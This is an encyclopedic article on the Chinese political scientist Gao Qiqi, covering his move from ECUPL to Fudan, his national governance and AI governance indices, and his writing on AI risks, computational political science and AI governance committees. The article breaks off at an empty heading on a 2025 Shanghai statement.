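# Gao Qiqi: career, books and work on AI governance

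## Training and university posts in Shanghai

Gao Qiqi (高奇琦) is a Chinese political scientist and a professor at the School of International Relations and Public Affairs of Fudan University in Shanghai. Gao first worked on comparative politics and ways of measuring how well states govern. Gao's later work is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), including its effects on the state and on relations between countries, and how governments might control it. Gao built this career at East China University of Political Science and Law (ECUPL), also in Shanghai, before joining Fudan, and many catalogues and article databases still list Gao at ECUPL. English-language publishers often print the name as Qiqi Gao, with the family name last.

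Gao is also a research fellow at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), which researches AI governance and brings together scholars, officials and companies from different countries. CGAIG says it opened at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 26 July 2025, with strong support from the Shanghai municipal government. *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026), CGAIG's report on a meeting at Fudan on 10 March 2026, lists both posts beside Gao's name. At the meeting, attended by nearly twenty Chinese and foreign specialists, Gao spoke about the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work, and called on all countries to take its governance seriously.

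### Comparative politics and state governance

Comparative politics is the branch of political science that compares the institutions and politics of different countries. A scholar might study why some states collect taxes well and others badly, either by comparing a few cases or by analyzing many statistically. Western universities founded the field and led it through the twentieth century. Chinese universities came to it late because for decades they hardly taught political science.

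According to Zhang (2019), *21 世纪以来中国政治学研究方法的转型*, a survey of changes in Chinese political science methods, the government closed the country's political science departments when it reorganised the universities in 1952, and the study of Marxism took their place. Peking University, Renmin University and Fudan reopened departments in 1964, but these concentrated on the international communist movement and national liberation movements, and the Cultural Revolution stopped even that work in 1966. Zhang dates the revival to March 1979, when Deng Xiaoping said in a speech that the country had neglected political science, law, sociology and the study of world politics for many years and now had to catch up.

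Zhang counts six research methods in use before the twenty-first century. One was class analysis, which starts from the Marxist theory of class conflict and revolution. Another was the speculative method, in which scholars derived a political doctrine from basic values and used it to explain events. At ECUPL, Gao scored countries against one another on a common scale, which differs from both methods.

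"State governance" translates 国家治理 (*guojia zhili*), the Chinese term for how a state runs its institutions and delivers results. Some translators prefer "national governance", which is why Gao's ranking of countries is called the National Governance Index in English. The Chinese term keeps the state at the centre, whereas "governance" in English-language political science often means steering by many bodies, of which the government is only one. The Chinese term became prominent in official language in 2013, when the Communist Party made modernising the country's governance system and governing capacity a goal of reform, and a large academic literature followed.

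Chinese scholars now also use the term when they write about AI. Yu and Huang (2025), in *The Shaping and Impact of Next Generation Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that general-purpose AI will reshape state governance in three stages. The technology is at first external to governance, then accompanies it, and finally exists in symbiosis with it. Gao's writing on AI is part of this discussion, which is mainly about how AI changes the state.

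### Posts at ECUPL

There is little public information about Gao's education. *Academic Organizations*, a page of Gao's staff profile at Fudan University, mentions a doctorate but no university, year or thesis subject. Gao's posts at ECUPL are better documented, though with few dates.

ECUPL dates from the reorganisation of 1952, when the government merged law and politics departments from several universities in eastern China into one specialised college. Law remains its main subject, but it also has a School of Government and an Institute of Political Science, and Gao belonged to both. The fullest list of Gao's positions is in an author biography on the website of Donner, a Dutch bookseller. According to the biography, Gao was director of the Institute of Political Science, a professor and a doctoral supervisor, which is a separate status in China because not every professor may supervise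 doctoral students. Gao also sat on ECUPL's Academic Committee, the body that reviews academic plans and assesses research at a Chinese university.

According to the biography, Gao also directed a second ECUPL institute, the Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Index. "Index" here most likely means a composite score used to rank countries or cities. Gao planned two such rankings, the National Governance Index and the State Participation Index in Global Governance, but the biography does not link them to either institute. Nor does it give the second institute's founding date or programme, or the years in which Gao held any of the posts. It describes Gao's position in 2019 or later, because it mentions a seat on a national committee for AI governance that the Chinese government created in 2019. When it was written, Gao was running an institute for political science and another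 for AI and data at the same time. Gao therefore moved into AI while at ECUPL, well before changing employer.

Gao's research grants followed the same course. Fudan University's *全面推进依法治国与国家治理现代化研究* (2025), an entry in his staff profile, describes a project on the rule of law and the modernisation of state governance. It was funded by the National Social Science Fund, the main state funder of such research in China. The profile also lists a project on China's part in reforming global governance. A third grant, described in Fudan University's *加快数字化发展与建设数字中国的政治保障研究* (2025), was for a "major project", the fund's highest class. It supported research on the political safeguards needed for Digital China, the state programme to digitalise the economy, government and society.

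The dates of the Digital China grant are doubtful. Fudan University lists it as running from August 2018 to September 2020, but the grant's title repeats a heading from the five-year plan that China adopted in March 2021. Two of Gao's articles give better evidence of the date. *基于大模型的知识生产与启蒙辩证法* (Gao, 2024), on how large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) affect the production of knowledge, and *New Breakthrough of General AI and Its Impact* (Gao, 2024), on the world economy and world politics, both acknowledge grant 21AZD021 from the same fund. The fund's numbers begin with the year of the award, so Gao won this grant in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

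### The move to Fudan

Gao moved to Fudan between the second half of 2024 and the start of June 2025. The earlier limit is based on the affiliations printed with Gao's articles in Chinese journals. The article on knowledge, in the first issue of *Jiangsu Social Sciences* for 2024, lists ECUPL's School of Government and Institute of Political Science. The article on the world economy, in that year's third issue of *International Review*, lists only the School of Government.

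The last ECUPL addresses of the year are in the fifth issues of two Shanghai university journals. *Holistic Alignment Based Technological Diffusion* (Gao and Zhang 2024), an article on open and closed language models written with Zhang Haomiao of the School of Government, again lists both the school and the institute. *Remedial Responsibility and Global Basic Income in the Era of Large Models* (Gao 2024) lists the school. Both journals come out every two months, so their fifth issues date from about September. But authors supply their addresses with the manuscript or the proofs, often months before an issue appears, so Gao could have changed jobs before these issues came out.

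The latest possible date for Gao's move to Fudan is better established. Fudan's *AI in Political Science* (2025), the programme of an international conference on 7 and 8 June 2025, gives Gao's affiliation as Fudan. This is unlikely to be a mistake, because one of the organisers was the School of International Relations and Public Affairs, where Gao is now a professor. Fudan-IAS, the university's institute for advanced study in the social sciences and another of the organisers, lists the conference under the same dates.

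Gao moved from ECUPL, a university built around law, to Fudan University, one of the three universities where political science had restarted in 1964. Gao had run an institute of political science at ECUPL, but Fudan lists Gao as a professor and doctoral supervisor in international politics.

Gao's talk at the June conference also helps explain why so many pages still name ECUPL. It was about the coexistence and "dual alignment" of people and large models, the idea that people have to adjust to the models as well as the models to people. The talk had the same title as Gao (2024), *人与大模型的共在与双重对齐*, an article that *Zhejiang Social Sciences* had published the year before with an ECUPL address. Readers who look up this work will see a different employer depending on whether they find the article or the talk first.

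Journals do not update an author's affiliation when the author changes jobs, and databases copy the affiliation along with the abstract. Everything Gao published while at ECUPL will therefore continue to list ECUPL, and booksellers' biographies go out of date in the same way. An ECUPL affiliation on an article from 2024 or earlier correctly records where Gao worked when submitting it. A page is out of date only if it lists ECUPL as Gao's current post.

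Newer pages have been slow to reflect Gao's move. CGAIG's website lists Ye and Gao's September 2025 paper, *Global Order in the Era of Large Models*, but gives no address for either author. Gao's staff profile at Fudan is sparse. Its entries for research projects date from 9 September 2025, at least three months after the move, and its list of academic organisations is empty.

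## Governance indices and the first books on AI

Before AI became his main subject, Gao's best-known projects at ECUPL were two rankings of countries. The State Participation Index in Global Governance (SPIGG) ranks countries by their part in world affairs, and the National Governance Index (NGI) ranks them by how well they govern.

In *全球治理视域中的中国视角中国方案*, an article for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily*, Gu and Gao (2017) describe a Chinese view of global governance, the way states and international bodies handle problems that cross borders. The view's features include attention to context, balance and change over time. In their account, Western scholars look for short, clear laws, while Chinese thinkers attach to a general rule the conditions under which it works, and accept some vagueness as a result. A traditional Chinese thinker asked to choose between efficiency and fairness would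 look for a balance between them, in the spirit of yin and yang in the *Book of Changes*. Gu and Gao also argue that an event such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union can be understood only as part of the whole course of European integration.

An index sits awkwardly with the first of these ideas, because its compilers apply the same indicators to every state, whatever its circumstances.

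### Ranking states by their part in world affairs

SPIGG probably first appeared in 2014. CGTN's *China retains A++ ranking in global governance index* (2022) and Tsinghua University's *In the Media* both describe the 2022 report as the ninth since 2014, but their wording is so similar that they may share a press release. In *China ranks No 4 in global governance*, a news report for the state newspaper *China Daily*, Cui (2016) calls the 2016 edition the fourth, which would put the first in 2013.

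The index covers 189 states, nearly all the members of the United Nations. ECUPL's Institute of Political Science and its partners score each state on many indicators under each of four headings (mechanisms, performance, decision-making and responsibility). In 2016 the United States came first, followed by France, the United Kingdom, China and Japan. Russia was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council outside the top five. According to Cui, China did well on its contribution to world economic output, and India did well on responsibility because it supplied many people to UN peace missions.

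At the launch of the 2016 report, Gao described two problems with globalisation. The first was unbalanced development, with rich economies growing slowly and poorer ones lacking finance and infrastructure. The second was the "clash of civilizations", the political scientist Samuel Huntington's phrase for conflict along cultural lines. Gao said China could offer a plan based on its achievements in governing itself, and that its traditional culture valued the inclusiveness globalisation needed.

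By 2022 the compilers were giving countries letter grades, and China, the United States and France kept the top grade, A++, in a report based on 2021 data. Western Europe, North America and China had the most influence, and West and Central Asia the least. The compilers warned that an uneven recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic was strengthening the major powers and pushing many developing countries further out of global governance. Part of the report, titled "A Glorious Decade", covered China's contributions since the Communist Party congress of November 2012. The compilers' partner was a research academy of the China International Communications Group, the state's foreign-language publisher. The group, then using a different English name, had also helped to issue the 2016 edition.

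A high rank in SPIGG partly reflects a country's size. All five leaders in 2016 were among the world's six largest economies, and a small country with honest courts and good schools gains little from a criterion such as share of world output. China can therefore rank near the top of SPIGG and lower in rankings of domestic governance. Jing and Ren (2022), in *Chinese Governance from a Comparative Perspective*, examined 20 influential governance indices published between 2000 and 2020 and found that China ranked in the middle overall, with a slight rise over time.

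### The National Governance Index and the case for Chinese rankings

The NGI belongs to this second kind of ranking. Xi, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2023) name ECUPL's reports on it as a representative Chinese index of overall governance in their Peking University working paper, *国家治理指数和发展中国家现代化道路*. They give its years as "2025-2022", most likely a misprint for 2015 to 2022. They judge that Chinese indices still trail Western ones in number, scale, range of policies covered and influence.

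Xi and colleagues argue that China and other developing countries need their own indices because the leading ones build in Western ideas of good government. Their main example is the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which the World Bank launched in 1996. One of its six parts, "voice and accountability", depends largely on whether citizens elect their leaders. Xi and colleagues reply that people can also make themselves heard through petitions, letters and mayors' mailboxes, and they cite research in which Chinese city governments answered ordinary people's letters more readily than American local officials did. But elections also let people remove a government, which a mailbox does not. Better data cannot settle whether a good score should require elections, because that is a political choice.

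Xi and colleagues found that, across 21 indices, experts' ratings made up 57% of the content on average, objective data 30% and surveys of the public 6%. They then compared experts' ratings of corruption with the views of ordinary people in the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. The two agreed closely in developed countries but had almost no relation in developing ones. They conclude that experts partly judge a country by its wealth and political system. The mismatch could also arise because people in some countries are less willing to tell an interviewer what they know, a weakness of surveys that the paper mentions only briefly.

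Such scores can affect how governments spend money. Xi and colleagues note that under the Millennium Challenge Account, an American aid programme, a poor country could apply only if it ranked in the top half of low-income countries for control of corruption.

In *用大数据构建国家治理指数体系*, an opinion article on the website of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, Li Lipeng complains that Western-led indices do not give China enough credit for its recent development, and wants Chinese scholars to build a rival from large collections of data. Li argues that this index would make "state governance" measurable and carry Chinese ideas abroad, since governments watch their rankings and may change their conduct to improve them. These aims can conflict, because a compiler who wants a ranking to win credit for one country has a reason to choose indicators on which that country does well.

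### How weights change a ranking

Even when everyone accepts the data, the compiler has to decide how much each indicator counts. In the simplest kind of index with three indicators, a country's total is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

where each x is a score from 0 to 100, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The two countries below are invented.

| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
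| Economic output | 90 | 50 |
| Public safety | 60 | 70 |
| Access to health care | 40 | 80 |
| Total with equal weights | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Total with half the weight on output and a quarter on each of the others | 70.0 | 62.5 |

Southland ranks first when all three indicators count equally, and Northland ranks first when output counts for half. If safety and health care keep equal weights, Northland overtakes Southland once output carries more than about 38.5% of the total weight, only five points above an equal share.

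Xi and colleagues tried this on the Rule of Law Index of the World Justice Project, an American organisation. The index gives equal weight to eight parts, so a country can make up for corruption by enforcing its laws better. Xi and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of weights at random and recalculated every country's place each time. Some countries moved by more than 20 places. The movement was often greatest in the middle and lower parts of the table, where most developing countries are.

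Chinese indices have this problem as much as Western ones, since their compilers must choose weights too. Xi and colleagues propose reporting several dimensions separately instead of giving a single overall ranking, so that readers can see different styles of government. They also want compilers to rely more on ordinary people's experience and to track each country's results over time. A ranking such as the NGI conflicts with their first proposal, though they name it as one of China's better-known efforts.

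### From governance indices to an index of AI governance

Gao has since helped to build an index of AI governance at Fudan. CGAIG released it on 17 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and its English notice, *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, lists Gao as a core team member. The full report, *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), details the sources and calculations.

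The team scored 40 economies on 37 indicators under four headings: capability, responsibility, shared benefit (普惠) and sustainability. Its data run to May 2026 and come mostly from public databases, including those of the OECD, a club of mainly rich countries, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and computing power. Where a few countries have enormous values, the team first takes logarithms, which reduces the distance between them and everyone else. It then converts each indicator to a common scale:

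score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The weakest country gets 0 and the strongest 100. For measures of harm, such as AI incidents, the team reverses the scale. It fills gaps in the data with estimates from countries with similar results on other indicators.

The 37 indicators fall into 11 groups. The team averages the indicators in each group, then the groups under each heading, and finally the four headings, using equal weights at every step. An indicator's influence on the total therefore depends on how many indicators are in its group and how many groups are under its heading. The number of AI incidents is one of three indicators in one of two groups under responsibility, so its weight is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/24. The number of supercomputers is one of four indicators in one of three groups under capability, so its weight is half as large, at 1/4 × 1/3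 × 1/4, or 1/48. Chen and colleagues accept such differences because they do not want one side of governance to gain weight just from having more indicators.

The United States came first with 77.5 points and China second with 71.4, well ahead of France (57.6) and Canada (53.3). The average was 39.3. The American lead came mainly from capability, where the United States scored 95.9. China scored highest on shared benefit, with 75.1, while the United States scored only 60.4.

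The gap between the two countries depends a good deal on the choice of headings. If the team had left out shared benefit and averaged the other three, the United States would have had about 83 points and China about 70, a gap of 13 points instead of 6. The order of the two countries is harder to change. For China to take the lead, responsibility and shared benefit would each have needed more than 36% of the total weight, up from 25%, with the extra taken equally from capability and sustainability.

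Chen and colleagues added their own index because they think two existing ones pay too little attention to whether poorer countries can obtain and afford AI. They regard Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool as mainly a measure of technical strength, and a 2025 index by the Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi and a team as a way of diagnosing how mature a country's AI governance is. Their heading of shared benefit therefore includes the supply of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the number of languages that models support, and aid for digital infrastructure. They acknowledge that the design expresses a view of governance, and say it closely matches the principles that China promotes.

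That candour makes the values easy to see, but some of the measurements are open to doubt. China came first on 12 of the 37 indicators, including AI papers, connected devices, renewable energy capacity and people with AI skills. All four are totals, which tend to be larger in countries with more people. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that good AI governance is independent of economic size, because Canada, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries rank higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Those cases show that size is not the only factor, but a large country still has an advantage on many indicators.

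The report's treatment of aid is weaker. The team takes one indicator from OECD figures on "untied" aid, the OECD's term for aid that the recipient may spend on suppliers from any country. But in discussing China's score, the team praises aid without political conditions, which is different because a donor can make no political demands and still require the recipient to hire the donor's own companies.

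### The book on AI and blockchain

Gao was writing about AI long before this index. Donner's biography gives no reason for the change of subject. Li's article shows one connection between the two subjects, since Li wanted to build a governance index with big data and intelligent networks, but it is not evidence of what drew Gao to AI.

Gao's book on AI governance and the blockchain revolution was an early result of the change. Jiteng Zhang, a research fellow at ECUPL's Institute of Political Science, co-authored a later edition.

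A blockchain is a record that many computers keep at once. Users group new entries into a block, and a program calculates a short code, called a hash, from the block's contents. The next block includes that hash. If someone alters an old entry, its block produces a different hash and no longer matches the block after it. The other computers have their own copies, so they can reject the altered version. In a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's, common rules determine who may add the next block, and no central office has to approve it.

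A blockchain is useful in government when several bodies need a shared record but do not trust any one of them to keep it. For example, a regulator and a group of AI companies could use one to record the results of safety tests, and no company could later change a bad result unnoticed. The technology does not check whether entries are true, so if a company reported a test it had never run, the blockchain would preserve the false report too.

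## Articles on AI and the state since 2023

To use or regulate blockchains, language models and similar technology, governments need staff who understand it, but many people with that knowledge work for technology companies. Since 2023 Gao has written about this problem in China, the global dangers of advanced AI, and how political scientists should study both.

### State digital capacity

Gao (2023) set out the domestic problem in *National Digital Capacity*, published in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It appeared in the year's first issue, so Gao almost certainly wrote it before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The companies it discusses are internet platforms.

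Gao divides a state's ability to govern into capacities for order, empowerment and innovation. State digital capacity (国家数字能力) consists of the digital versions of these. For example, blocking online fraud would come under digital order, and helping villagers use public services by phone under digital empowerment.

Gao then sorts states by autonomy and embeddedness. Autonomy is a state's ability to pursue its own aims without giving in to private interests. Embeddedness is the closeness of its ties with companies and citizens. The sociologist Peter Evans made the pair well known in the 1990s with a study of industrial policy in Brazil, India and South Korea, in which he argued that a state needs both. The names of Gao's four types suggest this arrangement:

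| | High embeddedness | Low embeddedness |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | Strong two-sided balance | Strong state control |
| Low autonomy | Societal flexibility | Two-sided vulnerability |

Gao classifies China under societal flexibility, though foreign readers might expect to find it under strong state control. In Gao's account, the Chinese state reaches its digital goals mainly by delegating work to platform companies and encouraging the public to take part online. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, people opened their health codes in Alipay and WeChat, which private companies run. Gao warns that delegation has its own danger and wants China to move towards the balanced type.

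Gao (2026) explains the danger more fully in *Methodological Innovation, Topic Expansion, and Community Building in Computational Political Science*. Some scholars expect digital technology to strengthen the state, because governing depends on information and the state can now collect more. Gao replies that the state does not fully control the skills needed to use that information. Platforms are far ahead of it in talent and in understanding new technology, and the state mostly reacts to what they do. Gao gives no figures for this gap.

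Shortly before the 2023 article, Chinese regulators took steps that weak governments could hardly have taken. They stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group in November 2020 and fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021. But a regulator needs only legal power to fine a company, and it needs engineers to judge whether the company's algorithm treats users fairly. If the best engineers work for the company, the regulator has to rely on the company's own account.

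Gao's remedy is hard to apply for the same reason. The state is supposed to become more independent of the companies while still depending on them for new technology. Gao accepts that very strict regulation would slow innovation and that having no regulation would also do harm. Gao therefore suggests that most innovation take place in "regulatory sandboxes", where companies try out products on a limited scale under looser rules. Sandboxes help with new products, but they do not show how strictly a government should regulate a platform that already has hundreds of millions of users.

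### The three risks and technological multilateralism

After ChatGPT's release, Gao turned to general-purpose AI. In a 2023 article in the journal *Contemporary World* (issue 5), Gao proposed a framework for the global governance of GPT technology, the family of models behind ChatGPT. Gao's 2026 article cites it on three risks that could follow if these models hasten artificial general intelligence: unemployment (失业), disorder (失序) and loss of control (失控). All three Chinese terms begin with the character for "lose".

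These risks call for different remedies. A company can cause unemployment with a system that works as intended, and a government can respond with taxes and benefits. Gao's 2024 article on a global basic income deals with this kind of response. Disorder can come from people who misuse a working system, for instance to commit fraud or forge evidence. Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct the system, a problem that benefits would not solve. Gao and the other signatories of a 2025 statement in Shanghai were also concerned about this risk.

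Gao named the framework "technological multilateralism" (技术多边主义). In diplomacy, multilateralism means that several states act under rules they have agreed on, instead of letting the strongest set the terms. The case for it is strong for AI because people can use a model far from the country that trained it, and a government that restricts its own companies may fear that others will overtake them.

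In the 2026 article, Gao takes the Hollywood strikes of 2023, in which writers and actors sought protection from AI among other things, as a sign of worldwide unease, and writes that the United Nations should start a governance mechanism if such problems spread. The web pages Gao cites were last accessed in May 2025, so the draft probably dates from about then. In August of that year, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, neither of which can give orders to a state or a company.

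Gao also suggests that blockchains could make international agreements more reliable. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically once certain conditions hold. For example, states could use one to pay any member from a common fund when its unemployment rate passes 10%. No government could block the payment, but someone would still have to report the unemployment rate honestly.

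Gao also suggests a global digital currency, which would give global governance a source of income and more legitimacy. Gao's own account of Bitcoin shows why this would be difficult. Some enthusiasts saw Bitcoin as the start of a virtual nation, but Gao argues that this idea was attractive only while governments tolerated the currency. As governments tightened their rules and issued their own digital currencies, they took for themselves some of the new power that came with digital currency. They would have the same reasons to resist a global currency they did not control.

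In their 2025 paper on global order, Ye and Gao apply the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between "system" and "lifeworld" to the companies that make AI models. In the system, money and administrative power coordinate people's actions, while in the lifeworld people reach a shared understanding by talking to one another. Ye and Gao place closed models such as GPT on the side of the system. They argue that such models need enormous amounts of data and computing power, which favours monopoly, and that they strengthen an order centred on the United States and spread knowledge in one direction. They see DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, as a force for a global order that countries build through discussion.

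The contrast is too sharp. A university in Kenya can download a DeepSeek model and adapt it to local needs, which it cannot do with a model that stays on an American company's servers. But the university has no say in what DeepSeek trains next or on which data. The difference also does not follow national lines, since OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Open models give users more independence, but states would still have to negotiate common rules.

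### Computational political science

China's 2024 list of academic disciplines includes computational political science as one of ten branches of political science, alongside older ones such as comparative politics and international relations. Gao presents the new branch as political science's response to Digital China, a government programme. The programme's February 2023 plan calls for new university courses, new research centres and officials who think digitally.

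Scholars had considered several other names. Gao thought "intelligent politics" was too narrow, because digital technology also includes blockchains and cloud computing. "The politics of science and technology" would have been broader, covering space and carbon emissions as well. Gao thought "technology politics" leaned too far towards criticism and offered little that was constructive. The chosen name emphasises measurement, as Gao's governance indices had done.

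The state also funds Gao's research in this area, through the grant on political safeguards for Digital China. The dates that Fudan University gives for the grant are in doubt because "Digital China" is paired with "accelerate digital development", as in the 2021 five-year plan. The words "Digital China" alone would not raise this doubt, since Xi Jinping traced his call to speed up its construction to 2017 in a speech that Fudan's School of Marxism reprinted in 2022.

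The grant number 21AZD021, which appears in several of Gao's articles, may belong to his grant on the rule of law and state governance rather than the one on Digital China. Ye and Gao describe 21AZD021 as a "key project", which is how Fudan University lists the rule of law grant. Fudan lists the Digital China grant as a "major project", which is one class higher.

### Using computers to study politics

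Gao sums up the new field in two phrases. "Computing empowers politics" (用计算赋能政治) means applying computer science methods to political questions. "Politics guides computing" (用政治引领计算) means using political science concepts to study the digital revolution.

One method Gao proposes is forecasting with GDELT, a Google-supported database that software compiles from decades of news reports. The software records who did what to whom, when and where. A researcher can count the protests or threats in each month, train a model on the earlier months and check its forecasts against later ones. The models Gao considers suitable include long short-term memory networks, which process the months in order and carry information forward, and transformers, which compare all the months directly.

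The events that governments most want to foresee are rare, which limits how useful forecasts can be. Suppose a crisis occurs in 100 of 10,000 months, and a model predicts 90% of the crises but also gives a false warning in 5% of the months without one. It will give 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its warnings will be right. News data can also be misleading, because a rise in recorded protests may only mean that more journalists were reporting them.

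Gao also wants to use language models to analyse speeches, debates and policy documents. Political scientists have long labelled such texts by hand or used topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. Newer models can use a word's context to identify, for example, whether a speaker mentions a treaty approvingly. Gao suggests training an open model further on political science texts and connecting it to a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relations between them, to help it retrieve information. Researchers would still need to compare a sample of the model's labels with human ones, since a model can make the same mistake in thousands of documents.

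Other models could analyse speech and video, including micro-expressions (brief facial movements). This is Gao's least convincing suggestion, because psychologists disagree about how reliably facial expressions show what people feel, let alone what politicians intend.

Gao wants the field to build working systems as well as explain events. One system would combine data from many sources as they arrive, run forecasts and display the results on a screen, where officials could ask questions in ordinary language. Encryption and similar techniques would protect the data. A second system would simulate policies with many AI agents, programs that each play a part such as a ministry, a company or a voter. The agents would respond to a proposed policy and to one another, and the researcher would then change the conditions and run the simulation again.

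At Fudan University's conference in June 2025, Zhongyu Wei of Fudan presented SocioVerse, an ambitious social simulation that combines language-model agents with a pool of ten million real users. Real data help make the agents resemble the population, but do not guarantee that the agents will react to a new policy as people would. The best check is to simulate a policy whose results are already known, preferably one that is not in the language model's training data.

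### Using political science to study computing

Gao lists nine areas of research for the other half of the field, including the digital state, political parties, democracy, nationalism and labour. Many of the questions have no obvious answer. For example, people who complain on social media may feel less need to protest in the street, or their complaints may persuade others to join them.

Gao is less even-handed about political parties. Gao asks whether digital technology will weaken Western parties or push them to extremes, but notes only that the Chinese Communist Party makes full use of digital tools, and says the effect on party organisation needs further observation. Scholars who present their discipline as serving a state programme may find it easier to ask hard questions about other countries.

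Gao lists digital sovereignty first. Sovereignty means final authority over a territory, and Gao asks what happens to it in countries whose own companies cannot build large models. Schools, courts and ministries in such a country may all depend on a foreign model. If the developer changes or withdraws the model, the government may be unable to do anything about it.

Gao then adds "robot sovereignty" (机器人主权), which Gao expects to become part of digital sovereignty because AI agents show some autonomy. Gao asks whether it will challenge the authority of states or the autonomy of human beings. But the ability to act autonomously does not amount to sovereignty, which is a claim to authority that others recognise. A self-driving car chooses its own route but has no right to do so against its owner's wishes. AI agents could still weaken a state's control, for instance by moving money faster than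 regulators can follow, so Gao's question about states is a good one even without the idea that robots might be sovereign.

Gao supports the idea by claiming that ChatGPT already shows some features of consciousness and that more advanced AI will probably develop a consciousness of its own. The source is a CBS News interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton said that AI systems probably did not have much self-awareness yet and that in this sense he did not think they were conscious, though he expected them to become so in time. The interview supports Gao's prediction but not the claim about ChatGPT.

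A more confident statement from Hinton would still have been an expert's opinion, not a measurement. ChatGPT's own words are also weak evidence, because it learned from text in which people describe their thoughts and feelings, and it can produce similar descriptions whether or not it has any. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, but Gao does not need one to study the political effects of AI agents, since an agent can act without supervision and cause harm even if it feels nothing.

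### Studying what has not happened yet

Gao also proposes two methods for studying the future. In "exploratory speculation" (探索性思辨), scholars start from political philosophy and make judgments about events that are under way or still to come. In "imaginative narrative" (想象性叙事), they describe a possible future as a story, which Gao distinguishes from science fiction by its realism. Gao justifies both methods by arguing that many of the dangers of general AI have not occurred, so there are no data on them, and scholars who wait for data may be too late to help.

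Such work is hard to test. Two scholars can start from the same facts and tell opposite stories about 2040, and events before then may not show which was better. A vivid story can also seem more likely than it is, because each added detail makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true in full.

Gao is right that scholars cannot study a worldwide loss of control by collecting past cases, and governments have long used imagined scenarios to prepare for wars they hoped to avoid. The method would be more useful if authors stated what they expected to see along the way, by what date and with what probability, so that readers could check the early steps. Some evidence is already available. The Hollywood strikes that Gao mentions were partly about AI and jobs, and researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model stops when told to.

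Gao goes further with the idea of an "effect future" (效果未来), in which people start from an ideal goal and build the future towards it. He adapts the term from "effective history", a concept of the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, which Gao takes to mean that people reconstruct history with some effect in mind. Gadamer's main point, however, was that the past has already shaped the people who interpret it, so they can never view it from outside. Gao's version is closer to planning and may help people choose a goal, but a scholar who wants a particular future can easily overestimate its chances.

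Gao's June 2025 talk on the coexistence and "dual alignment" of people and large models had the subtitle "A Future Generative Approach", which suggests a similar interest in shaping the future. Fudan University's programme lists the talk in a session on language tools for social research. AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean only making a model act as people intend, but Gao's term also covers people's adjustment to the model.

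People already adjust to AI when they learn to write clearer instructions or check a model's answers. But a company can change a model for millions of users at once, while each user can change only their own habits. If people adapt to models that a few companies control, those companies gain influence over how people think and work. This is close to the one-way spread of knowledge that Ye and Gao criticise in GPT, so dual alignment needs some account of which human habits should change and who may decide.

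## Advisory roles and the 2025 Shanghai statement on AI safety

Gao has sat on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI and, along with some of the field's best-known scientists, has signed a statement on AI safety.

### The national committee on AI governance

China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up the National New Generation AI Governance Specialist Committee in early 2019. The phrase "new generation" comes from the national AI plan of July 2017, which called for ethical norms and laws as well as new technology. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chaired the committee. Donner's biography describes Gao as one of its eight members.

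Gao would have had little reason to invent a seat on such a small and public committee, so it is safe to say that Gao was a member at some time after early 2019. It is unclear whether Gao still is, because the biography is undated and still lists Gao at ECUPL, and descriptions of Gao from July 2025 and March 2026 do not mention the committee.

The committee gives advice and publishes guidance, but it cannot make law, license products or fine companies. Those powers belong to bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, which joined six other departments in issuing binding rules on generative AI in 2023.

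In June 2019 the committee published eight principles for "responsible AI": harmony, fairness, sharing, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and agile governance. Under sharing, the committee warned against monopolies of data and platforms, a problem close to the one Gao later described in the article on state digital capacity. Under safety, it asked developers to make their systems easier to explain, audit and trace. Under agile governance, which means adjusting the rules as the technology changes, it also called for continuing research into the risks of more advanced AI.

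The committee's ethical norms of September 2021 are longer and more like instructions. They begin with six general requirements, including human well-being, privacy and human control, and then set out duties for managing, developing, supplying and using AI. The strongest passage is the one on control, under which people should be free to refuse an AI service, to stop dealing with an AI system at any time and to suspend its operation. But the norms carry no penalties of their own, so a company that ignored them would be in legal trouble only if it also broke a law.

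The committee issued both documents in its own name. Gao's membership does not show that Gao drafted any part of them, or even that Gao was a member when each was issued.

### Learned societies and the Fudan centre

Donner's biography also lists three posts as vice-chair, again without dates. One is on the China Communications Society's committee for cyberspace security strategy and law. "Communications" here means telecommunications, so the post connected Gao with engineers as well as lawyers. The others are at the Shanghai Big Data Social Application Research Association and the "Shanghai American Society", most likely an association of scholars who study the United States. Chinese learned societies often have several vice-chairs at once, and the titles alone are little evidence of how much work Gao did.

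Gao's fellowship at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance is better documented, because the centre lists it. The centre's website also carries Gao's 2026 article, but that alone would not prove the fellowship, since research centres can publish work by people who hold no post there. The fellowship cannot have begun before July 2025, when the centre opened.

Other people run the centre, and CGAIG names Zhang Yi as deputy director and Yao Xu as secretary-general. Its secretariat is at the Fudan Development Institute, the university's think tank. CGAIG pays particular attention to countries with little AI capacity, which are also a focus of the AI governance index that Gao helped to build.

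### The Shanghai statement

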